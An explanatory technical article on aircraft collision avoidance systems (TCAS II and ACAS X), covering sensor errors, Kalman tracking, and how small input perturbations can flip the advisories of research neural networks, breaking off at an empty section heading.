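# Sensor noise in learned aircraft collision avoidance: how small input errors change advisories and lead to near collisions

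## How a collision avoidance system chooses its advice

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks the traffic around an aircraft and, when a collision looks likely within the next minute or so, tells the pilot or autopilot how to manoeuvre. Airspace design and flight planning keep most aircraft apart, and air traffic controllers or the pilots' own lookout deal with most of the remaining conflicts. The collision avoidance system is the last layer of protection and works independently of the other two. The aircraft that carries the system is called the ownship, and the other aircraft in the encounter is called the intruder.

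Designers judge these systems mainly by how often they allow a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come closer than 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically at the same time. Counting NMACs instead of collisions lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review from Stanford and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, puts the chance that an NMAC is also a collision below one in ten.

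Airliners today carry TCAS II, which follows fixed rules. Its intended successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table that engineers computed in advance. Most of the research on sensor noise uses neural networks that imitate an early version of one such table. These networks were built for research and are not avionics products.

### TCAS II and its rules

TCAS II (the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft up to once a second and gives two kinds of warning. A traffic advisory tells the crew to look for the other aircraft. A resolution advisory gives a vertical manoeuvre, which pilots train to follow at once. "Advisory" on its own means the system's output at a given moment, which is either a manoeuvre or "clear of conflict" when the system's own aircraft doesn't need one.

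TCAS II projects both flight paths forward at constant velocity and issues a warning if the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance both fall below set thresholds. It then projects a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react, and chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation. Finally, it selects the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that provides the required separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the required separation is 400 ft and the chosen direction is down. The options range from limiting the climb to 500 ft per minute, through not climbing, to descending at 1,500 or 2,500 ft per minute. TCAS II advises descending at 1,500 ft per minute because that is the gentlest option that achieves 400 ft.

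In simulation studies cited in the same review, TCAS cut the risk of a mid-air collision by an estimated factor of about 8 when one aircraft had it, and about 62 when both had it and both crews followed its advisories. Analysts usually express such results as a risk ratio, the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. A factor of 8 corresponds to a risk ratio of roughly 0.12 if the same share of NMACs end in collisions with and without the system.

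The projection assumes that everyone behaves as expected. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory, and their aircraft collided with another. TCAS also produces many nuisance alerts in dense traffic. Engineers have found this hard to fix by editing the rules, because changing one threshold can shift the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are difficult to predict.

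### ACAS X and its table

ACAS X uses a lookup table instead of the rules. For every point on a grid of encounter states, the table stores a score for each possible advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the best score. To compute the scores, the designers treat an encounter as a Markov decision process.

A Markov decision process is a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states (where the aircraft are and how they are moving), a set of actions (the advisories), the probability of each next state, and a reward or penalty at every step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. ACAS X treats the intruder's acceleration and the pilot's reaction time as random, with small accelerations more likely than large ones. Reaching a collision state carries a very large penalty. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory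 carries a smaller one, to discourage needless alerts. The state must also include the advisory now in force, because the model needs it to determine whether a new advisory is a reversal.

The score of advisory *a* in state *s* then follows from a single equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the reward for this step (negative for a penalty), P is the probability of moving to the next state s′, the sum is over all next states, and the maximum is over the advisories a′ available in that state. An advisory's score is its immediate reward plus the average value of the next state, assuming every later choice is the best one. Dynamic programming solves the equation backwards from zero seconds to collision, where the outcome is known, using the values at each step to compute those one step earlier until the table is complete.

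When both aircraft fly level at nearly the same altitude and the collision is still some way off, the best choice can be to give no advisory and wait until it is clearer whether the intruder will pass above or below. The table also gives no advisory when a collision is too close for any manoeuvre to prevent, since an alert would only add a penalty.

In flight, the true state almost never falls exactly on a grid point, so the software interpolates between neighbouring entries. The true state is also unknown, so the tracker combines successive sensor reports into a set of possible states, each with a weight. ACAS X averages the scores over that set and chooses the advisory with the best average. The standardised system therefore allows for sensor error when it chooses an advisory, in addition to any smoothing by the tracker. The research networks in the verification literature often lack this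 allowance. For example, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, model a controller that treats a single sampled state as exact.

### The variants

ACAS X is a family, and its members differ in the aircraft they serve and in the manoeuvres they can advise.

| Variant | Intended for | Manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Large crewed aircraft, as the replacement for TCAS II | Vertical, the same set as TCAS II |
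| ACAS Xu | Large unmanned aircraft | Vertical at gentler rates, and horizontal |
| ACAS sXu | Small drones | Vertical at gentler rates, and horizontal |
| ACAS Xr | Rotorcraft, crewed or not | Vertical at gentler rates, and horizontal |

A fifth version, Xo, adapts Xa to special operations such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. The horizontal manoeuvres exist because drones and helicopters often cannot climb or descend as quickly as an airliner. The software can also issue "blended" advisories, which command a turn and a vertical speed together (Rorie and Smith, *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr*).

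The best-known research networks cover only the horizontal part of an early ACAS Xu prototype, so results about them do not directly apply to the vertical logic of ACAS Xa, or even to the full ACAS Xu that regulators later approved.

### From inputs to a turn

The horizontal logic works from seven inputs:

- the range, or distance from ownship to intruder;
- the bearing, which is the angle to the intruder measured from the ownship's heading;
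- the relative heading, which is the intruder's direction of flight measured from the ownship's;
- the ownship's speed;
- the intruder's speed;
- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation;
- the previous advisory.

The sixth of these is a compromise to keep the table small enough to compute. Because a turn doesn't affect the vertical situation, the designers combine altitudes and climb rates into a single countdown.

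The system has five possible outputs. Clear of conflict means a turn rate of zero. Weak left and weak right mean 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right mean 3 degrees per second.

This example follows one update with the settings of Clavière and colleagues. The aircraft are at the same altitude, the ownship flies at 700 ft per second and the intruder at 600, and the ownship's sensors reach 8,000 ft. The intruder appears at that distance, dead ahead and flying straight at the ownship. The bearing is then 0 degrees, the relative heading is 180 degrees, the time to loss of vertical separation is zero, and the previous advisory is "clear of conflict". In the network version of the controller, the time to loss of vertical separation and the previous advisory determine which of 45 networks runs. That network takes the distance, bearing, relative heading and two speeds as inputs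 and outputs five scores.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that clear of conflict scores 0.90, each weak turn 0.40, strong left 0.12 and strong right 0.10. The controller chooses the advisory with the lowest score, which is strong right. The score margin, the gap between the best score and the second best, is only 0.02, which is unsurprising when a left turn would work about as well as a right one. The controller runs once per second, and in the model each command takes effect at the start of the next second. The ownship then begins to turn at 3 degrees per second, and the controller runs again on the new geometry. Because the previous advisory is now strong right, a different network computes the scores. The two aircraft close at 1,300 ft per second and would meet in about six seconds without a manoeuvre, so the controller makes about six decisions. Each decision after the first starts from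 a position that the earlier ones helped to create.

Some systems choose the advisory with the lowest score and others the one with the highest, which can confuse readers comparing papers. The 45 early-prototype networks produce something like a cost, so they favor the lowest score. HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, two simplified open-source systems that researchers modeled on ACAS X prototypes, favor the highest. The first handles turns, and the second handles climbs and descents. The two conventions are equivalent because a cost is a reward with its sign reversed, and Katz and colleagues use both descriptions for the ACAS X table itself.

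### Why anyone proposed a network

Tables of this kind grow quickly because each added variable multiplies the number of grid points by the number of values it can take, and every point needs a score for every advisory. The early ACAS Xu table took up over 2 GB, which Clavière and colleagues call too large for legacy avionics. The proposed alternative was to train small neural networks to reproduce the table's scores, with one network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine intervals of time to loss of vertical separation. The resulting 45 networks together occupy about 3 MB, which is more than 600 times smaller than the table. Clavière and colleagues, citing the original work on the networks, report that the new design also ran faster and alerted the ownship earlier.

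The argument for the networks is that they save storage, since they are trained to reproduce the table's scores rather than improve on its decisions. But ordinary data compression can shrink the table too, as Katz and colleagues point out, and ACAS Xu has since reached an approved standard with its tables still in place, so storage was evidently not an insuperable obstacle. Unlike a table, a network can't be inspected entry by entry, because it also returns scores for all the points between its training examples, and nobody wrote those scores down or checked them individually. This drawback, along with their small size and public availability, made the 45 networks one of the first test cases for neural network verification, the effort to prove properties of a network mathematically, and they have influenced research far more than aircraft.

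### What flies today

TCAS II is the collision avoidance system in operational use. US rules require it on turbine-powered aircraft with more than 30 seats or a take-off weight above 15,000 kg. The international threshold is lower, at 19 seats or 5,700 kg.

Regulators have approved ACAS Xa, but almost no aircraft use it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved its technical standard in 2020 and stopped accepting applications for new TCAS systems in 2022. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the FAA had still not certified a commercial version of Xa by the spring of 2026. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reported in June that Europe had also approved Xa for operation but that it had not been deployed there. The FAA did not issue the orders that allow manufacturers to certify ACAS Xu equipment until 2 March 2026. ACAS Xr has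 flown in NASA tests, but its standard was still unfinished in the first half of 2026. A product manager at ACSS, a company that makes TCAS equipment, told AIN that he expects to certify Xu in 2027, Xr around 2029 and Xa between 2035 and 2040. He put Xa last because current rules require it only on entirely new aircraft types. These are one manufacturer's estimates, and Congress could change the timeline for Xa.

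Congress became interested because an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people. The jet had TCAS II, which worked as designed. The crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before impact but no resolution advisory, because TCAS II suppresses those below 900 ft above the ground in a descent, and the aircraft were at around 300 ft. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) presented simulations by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents. ACAS Xa would have given the traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier, but it has the same altitude cut-off. With the cut-off lowered to 300 ft, the simulated risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. Equipping the helicopter with a developmental ACAS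 Xr cut the risk by more than half with no change to the jet's equipment. These figures describe variations on one accident, so they are weak evidence about the airspace as a whole, but they explain why the NTSB then recommended ACAS X for every aircraft that must now carry TCAS.

The House of Representatives passed the ALERT Act in April 2026. The version that its committees approved in March would have moved airliners straight to ACAS Xa, according to AIN's *Safety Bill Takes Step Forward in House with ADS-B In Requirements* (2026). The Senate's rival bill, the ROTOR Act, called only for an ACAS X action plan from the FAA. On 17 November 2026, leaders from both chambers announced an agreement in principle. Its central requirement is ADS-B In, a receiver for the positions that other aircraft broadcast, and the military provisions were still under negotiation, according to Walsh's *Lawmakers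 Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (2026). AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle* noted that there was no bill text yet, so it is unknown whether the ACAS X provisions will become law.

None of these systems appears to use a neural network to choose its advisory. The ACAS X equipment on the aircraft looks up its advisory in tables. The Air Current calls these "databases developed with machine learning", which describes how engineers produced them. Katz and colleagues, several of whom worked on ACAS X, mention neural networks only as research on compressing the table and as test cases for verification. They expect that regulators will need new processes to certify systems with learned components.

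## Sensor errors and how they reach the controller

Every sensor report that reaches the tracker contains some error, and some reports arrive late or not at all. The effect of an error depends on its size and on how it changes from one second to the next. A tracker can average out an error that varies at random, but it can't remove one that stays constant.

### What the sensors measure, and how well

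Most of the information comes from transponders, radio units that reply automatically to signals from ground radar and other aircraft. TCAS sends an interrogation and gets the intruder's range, altitude and bearing from the reply. The range comes from the time the reply takes, and the altitude is included in the message. The bearing comes from differences in the signal's strength and phase at the antenna. Katz and colleagues describe bearing as difficult to estimate and prone to errors that persist from one reading to the next. TCAS interrogates low-threat traffic every five seconds instead of every second, to limit the load on frequencies that air traffic control also uses.

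Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, modelled the TCAS sensor to test an early form of the table-based logic that became ACAS X. Their model added random errors to the sensor readings, with a standard deviation of 50 ft for range and 10 degrees for bearing. They assumed a bell-shaped distribution, so about two-thirds of readings fall within one standard deviation of the true value.

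When both errors are converted to feet, the bearing error is much larger than the other. A 1 degree error at 10,000 ft makes the intruder appear 10,000 × tan 1°, or about 175 ft, to one side of its true position. A 10 degree error at the same distance displaces it by about 1,750 ft, more than three times the horizontal limit for an NMAC. The displacement shrinks as the aircraft get closer, but a 10 degree error at 2,000 ft is still about 350 ft.

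TCAS II can tolerate bearing errors because it gives only vertical advisories. According to Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, its logic uses bearing only to suppress alerts when the projected miss distance is large. The horizontal logic of ACAS Xu and the networks that imitate it depend far more on bearing.

The altitude in the reply comes from the intruder's barometric altimeter, which converts air pressure into height. The ownship has no measurement of its own to compare it with. The transponder rounds the altitude to a multiple of 25 or 100 ft. *Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems* (Stroeve, Blom and colleagues, 2020) includes two further altimeter errors: a constant error from the location and condition of the pressure ports on the aircraft, and a varying error from the pressure sensor.

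Stroeve and colleagues note that the international standard, ICAO Annex 10, assumes larger altimeter errors than the equipment standards for TCAS II and ACAS Xa. Annex 10 also treats the whole error as constant during an encounter and uses a distribution in which very large errors are more common. A system's simulated performance can therefore depend on which standard the analyst follows.

With ADS-B, each aircraft works out its own position by satellite navigation and broadcasts it, along with its speed, its altitude, and codes for the accuracy of the position and speed. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) calls the data highly precise, but TCAS makes little use of them. Some TCAS units follow traffic with ADS-B at first, then switch to transponder measurements alone well before they issue an advisory. ACAS X can use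 ADS-B for the advisory itself once a transponder interrogation has confirmed the data.

Gliders, ultralights and some other small aircraft may carry no transponder, so an unmanned aircraft needs another way to detect them, such as radar. Wu and Lee, in *Impact of Airborne Radar Uncertainties on Detect-and-Avoid Systems' Performance*, simulated two levels of radar error, one from a flight test and one from the minimum accuracy that the radar standard, DO-366, requires. Cameras and infrared sensors can also detect these aircraft, but their performance is hard to model.

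The table converts the radar figures to feet and shows what each angular error amounts to at 10,000 ft.

| Measurement | Constant error | Random error | Displacement at 10,000 ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS range, as modelled | None assumed | 50 ft | |
| TCAS bearing, as modelled | None assumed | 10° | About 1,750 ft |
| Radar range, flight test | 18 ft | 33 ft | |
| Radar angle, flight test | None | 0.4° | 70 ft |
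| Radar range, DO-366 | 49 ft | 69 ft | |
| Radar angle, DO-366 | 0.5° | 1.0° | 87 ft constant, 175 ft random |

Radar measures bearing much more accurately than the TCAS antenna, but it measures altitude poorly because its angular errors apply vertically as well as horizontally. At the DO-366 level, the random altitude error at 10,000 ft exceeds the 100 ft vertical limit for an NMAC. Wu and Lee allowed their simulated pilots only horizontal manoeuvres, reasoning that vertical ones are much less reliable when the intruder's altitude is so uncertain.

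The ownship's instruments have errors too. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos assume that the ownship's altitude, vertical rate and heading are exact, whereas Stroeve and colleagues model errors in the ownship's measurements as well. Heading errors matter more in the newer ACAS Xa than in TCAS II, which uses the ownship's heading only to orient the traffic display. ACAS Xa also uses it to improve its estimate of how fast an intruder is moving sideways.

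### How errors behave over time

Speed is often harder to estimate than position because a tracker without a direct speed measurement has to infer it from changes in position. If two position reports one second apart each have an independent random error of 50 ft, the change in position has an error of √(50² + 50²), or about 71 ft, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The speed estimate therefore has an error of about 71 ft per second before any filtering.

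If that error is perpendicular to the path of an intruder flying at 600 ft per second, it rotates the estimated direction of flight by about 7 degrees. The relative heading, another input to the horizontal logic, is wrong by the same amount. With TCAS bearings, two independent sideways errors of 1,750 ft produce a speed error of nearly 2,500 ft per second, about four times the intruder's actual speed.

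Averaging reduces independent errors. In principle, averaging 25 readings of a stationary object would cut a 50 ft error to 10 ft. But at one reading per second, that takes 25 seconds, and an intruder moves during that time.

A constant error, or bias, by contrast, shifts the estimated position but not the estimated speed. If both reports place the intruder 50 ft too far north, the errors cancel when the positions are subtracted, but averaging more readings doesn't reduce the position error. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos leave biases out of their sensor model, so their results don't cover a position error that lasts for a whole encounter.

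Many real errors are somewhere in between and drift slowly. Stroeve and colleagues represent them with this equation:

eₜ = α eₜ₋₁ + nₜ

Here eₜ is the present error, eₜ₋₁ is the previous one, α sets how much of the previous error carries over, and nₜ is a new random error. When α is 0 the errors are independent, and as α approaches 1 they behave almost like a bias. With an illustrative value of 0.9, the speed error in the example above falls from 71 to about 22 ft per second. But position becomes harder to estimate, because a long average needs about 19 times as many readings to be as accurate as it would be with independent errors.

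Rounding mainly distorts the vertical rate. If an aircraft climbs steadily at 500 ft per minute and its transponder reports altitude in 100 ft steps, the reported altitude jumps once every 12 seconds. Comparing reports one second apart would give a climb rate of zero most of the time and 6,000 ft per minute at each jump. With 25 ft steps, the jumps come every three seconds and look like climbs of 1,500 ft per minute.

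The vertical rate also affects the horizontal logic, through the time to loss of vertical separation. If two aircraft are 500 ft apart vertically and closing at 1,000 ft per minute, they will be within 100 ft vertically in 24 seconds. An error of 500 ft per minute in the estimated closing rate changes the calculated time to 16 seconds if the estimate is too high, or 48 if it is too low. Because this time helps determine which of the 45 early-prototype networks runs, an error in vertical rate can cause the system to use a different network, with different scores.

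Delays matter most when the aircraft are closing fast. At 1,300 ft per second, a range that is one second old is 1,300 ft too long unless the tracker allows for its age. If it does, the remaining error comes from any acceleration during the delay. Dropouts, where a reply never arrives, force the tracker to project from old data for longer. An intruder that accelerates at 8 ft/s² during a five-second gap ends up 100 ft from where a constant-velocity projection would put it, and its velocity has changed by 40 ft per second.

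### How the tracker builds its estimate

The tracker handles these errors by repeatedly predicting and correcting its estimates. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos use Kalman filters, which store an estimate of each quantity together with its uncertainty. At each update, the filter projects the previous estimate forward and increases its uncertainty, because the intruder may have accelerated. It then moves the estimate part of the way towards the new measurement. The more uncertain the prediction is relative to the measurement, the further the estimate moves.

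Suppose the filter predicts a range of 9,000 ft with a standard deviation of 30 ft, and the sensor then reports 9,080 ft with a standard deviation of 50 ft. The filter raises its estimate by 30² / (30² + 50²), or about 26%, of the 80 ft difference. The new estimate is 9,021 ft, with a standard deviation of about 26 ft, which is smaller than that of the prediction or the measurement.

The filter estimates velocity in the same cycle. If the measured range is repeatedly longer than predicted, the filter lowers its estimate of the closing speed. Giving new measurements less weight makes the estimate smoother but also makes the filter slower to respond when the intruder turns.

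The general rule behind the cycle is Bayes' rule, applied once per update:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, and P(o | s′) is the chance of getting the new measurement o if the true state is s′. The sum projects the old probabilities forward, given the current advisory a. The symbol ∝ means that the results need scaling to add up to one. A state gains probability if the aircraft could plausibly have reached it and it fits the new measurement.

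Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos use a small set of weighted samples because an exact calculation would have to cover every possible state. For horizontal motion, they use an unscented Kalman filter, which represents the spread of possible positions and velocities with a few carefully chosen points. A separate calculation uses the ownship's vertical rate to estimate whether the pilot is following the current advisory. The system then forms every combination of the samples, so five horizontal samples and three possible pilot responses would give 15 possible states.

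A second Kalman filter estimates the intruder's altitude and vertical rate but passes on only its best estimate, because the designers expected little uncertainty in these values and wanted to save computing time. This is reasonable for the 25 ft altitude steps in their model but harder to justify for 100 ft steps, which are as large as the vertical limit for an NMAC.

ACAS X also takes input from several sensors. It keeps a separate track for each source and works out which tracks belong to the same aircraft from identification codes or, failing that, the distance between tracks. It then uses the best source for each aircraft. TCAS passes a single estimate to its decision logic and applies some rules for handling doubtful data. For example, according to Katz and colleagues, it withholds a resolution advisory when the intruder's track is highly uncertain.

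### Averaging the scores

In symbols, the averaging rule that ACAS X applies to its set of possible states is:

a* = argmax over a of Σ wᵢ Q(sᵢ, a)

Here sᵢ is a possible state, wᵢ is its weight, and Q(sᵢ, a) is the score of advisory a in that state. "Argmax" means the advisory with the largest sum.

Averaging can lead to a different advisory from the one that suits the most likely state. In an invented example, the intruder has a 60% chance of passing clear and a 40% chance of being on a collision course.

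| Advisory | Score if it will pass clear (weight 0.6) | Score if on a collision course (weight 0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 0 | −100 | −40 |
| Climb | −1 | −2 | −1.4 |

A controller that used only the most likely state would give no alert, because in that state no alert scores 0 and a climb scores −1. The averaging rule gives a climb advisory, because a 40% chance of collision far outweighs the small penalty for an unnecessary alert.

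The rule has a known flaw in that it accounts for uncertainty now but not after the next step, because each Q(sᵢ, a) comes from a table whose designers assumed that the controller would always know the exact state. The rule therefore does not favor actions for improving the sensors' view of the intruder. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expected this to matter little, because the choice of advisory hardly affects how well the system can track an intruder.

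The assumption can also make waiting look better than it is, a problem their argument doesn't cover. The score for waiting one second includes the benefit of choosing perfectly afterwards, but the next measurement may be just as poor.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested the optimised logic with their modelled TCAS sensor and again with perfect sensors. In encounters from a realistic airspace model, sensor noise increased the NMAC rate only slightly, from 6.1 to 7.0 per 100,000 encounters. It mainly increased alerts, from 12% of encounters to 20%. With the same noisy sensor, the optimised logic still had about half as many NMACs as TCAS and alerted less than half as often.

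The logic performed less well on an artificial set of encounters, many of them head-on. The NMAC rate rose from 1 to 29 per million, although a baseline of one event in a million runs is too small for a reliable ratio. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos link the weakness to bearing errors, because a large enough error gives the wrong heading for the intruder and the logic then fails to alert. A version that estimated the time to conflict from range and closing speed had 8 NMACs per million with the noisy sensor, but it alerted in 90% of encounters instead of 75%.

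These comparisons show that the whole design can outperform TCAS with a noisy sensor, but not how much of the benefit comes from averaging. Measuring that would require a run with the same table and a single best estimate.

### How sensor errors change the advice

Stroeve and colleagues studied the advisories by feeding modelled sensor errors into software versions of TCAS II and ACAS Xa that include the systems' tracking and decision logic. They ran each encounter 10,000 times.

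In one encounter, two aircraft fly level at the same altitude on a collision course. Without sensor errors, TCAS II tells the first aircraft to descend and the second to climb. With errors, it tells the first aircraft to climb in 50.6% of runs and to descend in 49.3%. Neither direction has much advantage when the aircraft are at the same altitude, so a small altitude error is enough to determine the advisory.

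The change of direction did little harm in this case. TCAS II units coordinate their advisories, so the second aircraft received climbs and descents in almost exactly the opposite proportions. Average vertical separation fell from 900 to 783 ft, and none of the runs with sensor errors alone ended in an NMAC.

The errors had a smaller effect in an encounter where one aircraft climbs towards another that is flying level. Without any advisory, the two would pass with 200 ft of vertical separation. The level aircraft's first advisory was to climb in the error-free run, but it was "do not descend" in 8.4% of the runs with errors. The timing of this first advisory had a standard deviation of 2.6 seconds.

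Stroeve and colleagues chose the two encounters as illustrations, so the percentages don't indicate how often errors change advisories in ordinary traffic. They do show that the common practice of simulating each encounter once with perfect sensors misses other possible outcomes. Stroeve makes the same criticism of validation studies for detect-and-avoid systems, which help drone pilots keep a safe distance from other aircraft.

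### Faulty, jammed and forged data

All these error models assume that the equipment is working. Stroeve and colleagues exclude failed sensors and readings far outside the normal range, which they say need a separate safety assessment.

Filtering can't correct some sensor errors, such as those from a faulty altimeter. Suppose an intruder is level with the ownship but its altimeter reads 1,000 ft too low. Each reply contains the same wrong altitude, so successive reports agree and the tracker becomes more certain of a separation that doesn't exist. Averaging scores over the possible states doesn't help either, because none of those states has the intruder at its true height. Another interrogation will normally return an altitude from the same altimeter.

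An independent measurement could reveal the fault. At a range of 10,000 ft, a height difference of 1,000 ft changes the elevation angle by nearly 6 degrees, well above the 1 degree random error in the radar standard. TCAS II has no such measurement because it relies on transponders.

A false ADS-B position is easier to detect, because the timing of a transponder reply gives an independent measure of range. If the broadcast position is 20,000 ft away but the reply time gives a range of 9,000 ft, at least one of them is wrong. Sideways errors are much harder to detect this way. At a range of 10,000 ft, a false position 1,000 ft to one side is still within the normal bearing error of the TCAS antenna.

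Jamming satellite navigation can degrade or remove ADS-B positions, but transponder ranging still works because it depends only on the timing of a radio reply. Jamming the transponder frequencies can cause missing replies, so the tracker has to extrapolate for longer. Forged signals can be harder to handle than missing ones because a tracker may treat them as ordinary measurements. ACAS Xa can use satellite positions for both its own aircraft and other traffic, which makes it more accurate in normal conditions but gives it more inputs to check.

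US authorities have limited means of detecting such interference as it happens. The Government Accountability Office found that the FAA lacked continuous monitoring for certain threats to the radio spectrum and generally investigated incidents after someone reported them. Ryan (2026) describes this finding in *FAA Explores New Interference Detection System*, along with an FAA request for technology to detect and locate interference across domestic and oceanic airspace. The FAA scheduled meetings with potential suppliers for October 2026 but gave no deployment date and did not specify exactly who would receive the alerts. Until continuous monitoring exists, incident reports will probably understate how often interference occurs.

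### Comparison with the errors studied in networks

Studies of the research networks often express a perturbation as a percentage of each input's range, which allows a rough comparison with real sensor errors. A 10 degree bearing error is 2.8% of a full circle, and the 7 degree heading error in the earlier example is 1.9% of one. A 50 ft range error is 0.6% of the 8,000 ft sensor range that Clavière and colleagues assume.

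Real errors are often far larger than the perturbations in these studies, especially when they come from raw TCAS bearings or faulty equipment. The difference is smaller for range, and the tracker reduces random errors before they reach the network. Equipment faults are harder to compare with these perturbations. Altitude isn't an input to the horizontal networks, so the 1,000 ft altimeter fault would appear only in the time to loss of vertical separation. With both aircraft in level flight, the correct value is zero, but the fault would make them appear to stay vertically separated.

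## Why a small input change can flip a network's advisory

A sensor error changes the advisory only if it changes which score is best. How large the error must be depends on how far apart the two best scores are and how quickly that gap changes with the inputs. Training affects both, because a network only approximates the table's scores.

### Training a network to imitate the table

Julian, Lopez and colleagues proposed the networks in 2016, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. The early ACAS Xu table supplied 120 million training examples, each pairing an encounter state with its five scores. A network passes the inputs through several layers of weighted sums and replaces negative results with zero after each hidden layer. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a penalty for errors.

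The first design was a single network with about 600,000 weights, and it took 50 times as long to run as the table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) removed the delay by using the 45 small networks instead. Each has about 11,000 weights and covers one combination of previous advisory and time band, so a decision needs far less calculation.

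The usual loss for this kind of task is the squared error, which measures how close the network's scores are to the table's but ignores their order. That is a problem because the best and second-best scores are close in many states. Suppose the table's top two scores are 10.0 for a left turn and 9.9 for a right turn, with higher scores better. A network that outputs 9.94 and 9.96 has a total squared error of only 0.007 but chooses the wrong turn. Outputs of 10.5 and 9.4 have a much larger error of 0.5 but keep the right order.

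Julian and his co-authors therefore used an asymmetric loss. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give a version of it for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. If e is the network's score minus the table's, the loss for each advisory is:

- e² if the best advisory's score is too high or another advisory's score is too low;
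- c(e² + |e|) if another advisory's score is too high;
- c(N − 1)(e² + |e|) if the best advisory's score is too low.

N is the number of advisories, and c is a constant set to 40. The factor N − 1 compensates for the fact that only one of the N advisories is best. With five advisories, the outputs 9.94 and 9.96 now give a loss of 12.7, while 10.5 and 9.4 still give 0.5. In the original single network, this kind of loss preserved 90–94% of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72–74% for plain squared error.

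Training a network to output only the best advisory would be simpler, but the averaging rule in ACAS X uses scores. The asymmetric loss preserves the scores, though it tends to exaggerate the gap between the best advisory and the next. A larger gap doesn't necessarily make the advisory more tolerant of noise. If left is best at one grid point and right is best at the next, their scores must cross somewhere between the two points, and larger gaps on both sides make the crossing steeper.

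### The margin bound

The score margin m limits how small a perturbation can flip the advisory. Let a be the best advisory for the true input x, and let b be any rival. With higher scores better, the gap between them is:

D(x) = Q(x, a) − Q(x, b)

The margin m is the smallest of these gaps across all rival advisories. The subtraction is reversed for the early-prototype networks, which select the advisory with the lowest score.

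Now suppose that no gap can change by more than L for each unit of change in the input. If a perturbation δ has size ‖δ‖, then every gap satisfies:

D(x + δ) ≥ m − L‖δ‖

The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ is smaller than m/L, so advisory a still ranks first and a perturbation that small cannot flip the decision. L is a Lipschitz constant, and its value depends on how the analyst combines feet, degrees and seconds into one measure of size. Julian et al. scale each input so that its full range has length one, which makes a perturbation of 0.01 equal to 1% of the range.

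Published versions of the bound often contain an extra factor because they define L differently. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018), L limits the change in the whole list of scores, measured as a straight-line distance. The guaranteed distance is then m/(√2 L), since in the worst case the best score falls and a rival rises by the same amount. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) also gives m/(2L) for noise that can change every input independently up to a fixed limit, because L here limits the change in each score and two scores can move in opposite directions.

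These versions can be much more cautious than one based on the gaps between scores. For example, a range error that raises both turn scores equally can't change which turn is better, but it still counts as a threat under a limit on individual scores.

A perturbation larger than m/L may still leave the advisory unchanged, particularly if L comes from a steep part of the input space far from the encounter. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) gives a less conservative guarantee by calculating L only for inputs near the one in question. Formal checks of local robustness can search for an actual flip. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews networks built with a known L, for which a single run gives both the advisory and the distance within which it is guaranteed not to change.

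### A worked example with two turns

Suppose an intruder is flying towards the ownship on a parallel, opposite course. A positive bearing θ means that the intruder is to the right, so a left turn increases the separation. The invented scores, with higher better, are:

Q(left) = 0.5 + 0.01θ

Q(right) = 0.5 − 0.01θ

The two scores are equal at zero bearing, and the gap between them changes by 0.02 per degree, so L is 0.02. At a true bearing of 3 degrees, left scores 0.53 and right scores 0.47, so the margin m is 0.06 and m/L is 3 degrees. The bound is exact here because the scores are straight lines, so an error of more than 3 degrees to the left flips the advisory.

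The TCAS bearing error from the previous section has a standard deviation of 10 degrees. If that error reached the controller unfiltered, it would flip the advisory about 38% of the time. A tracker that reduced the standard deviation to 2 degrees would lower this to about 7%.

The previous advisory makes a second flip less likely. Suppose left is in force and the designers subtract 0.1 from the score for right to discourage reversals. The scores cross at −5 degrees instead of zero, so an intruder at 3 degrees is 8 degrees from the boundary. The unfiltered error would cause a reversal about 21% of the time, and the filtered error would almost never cause one.

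### Three causes of a flip

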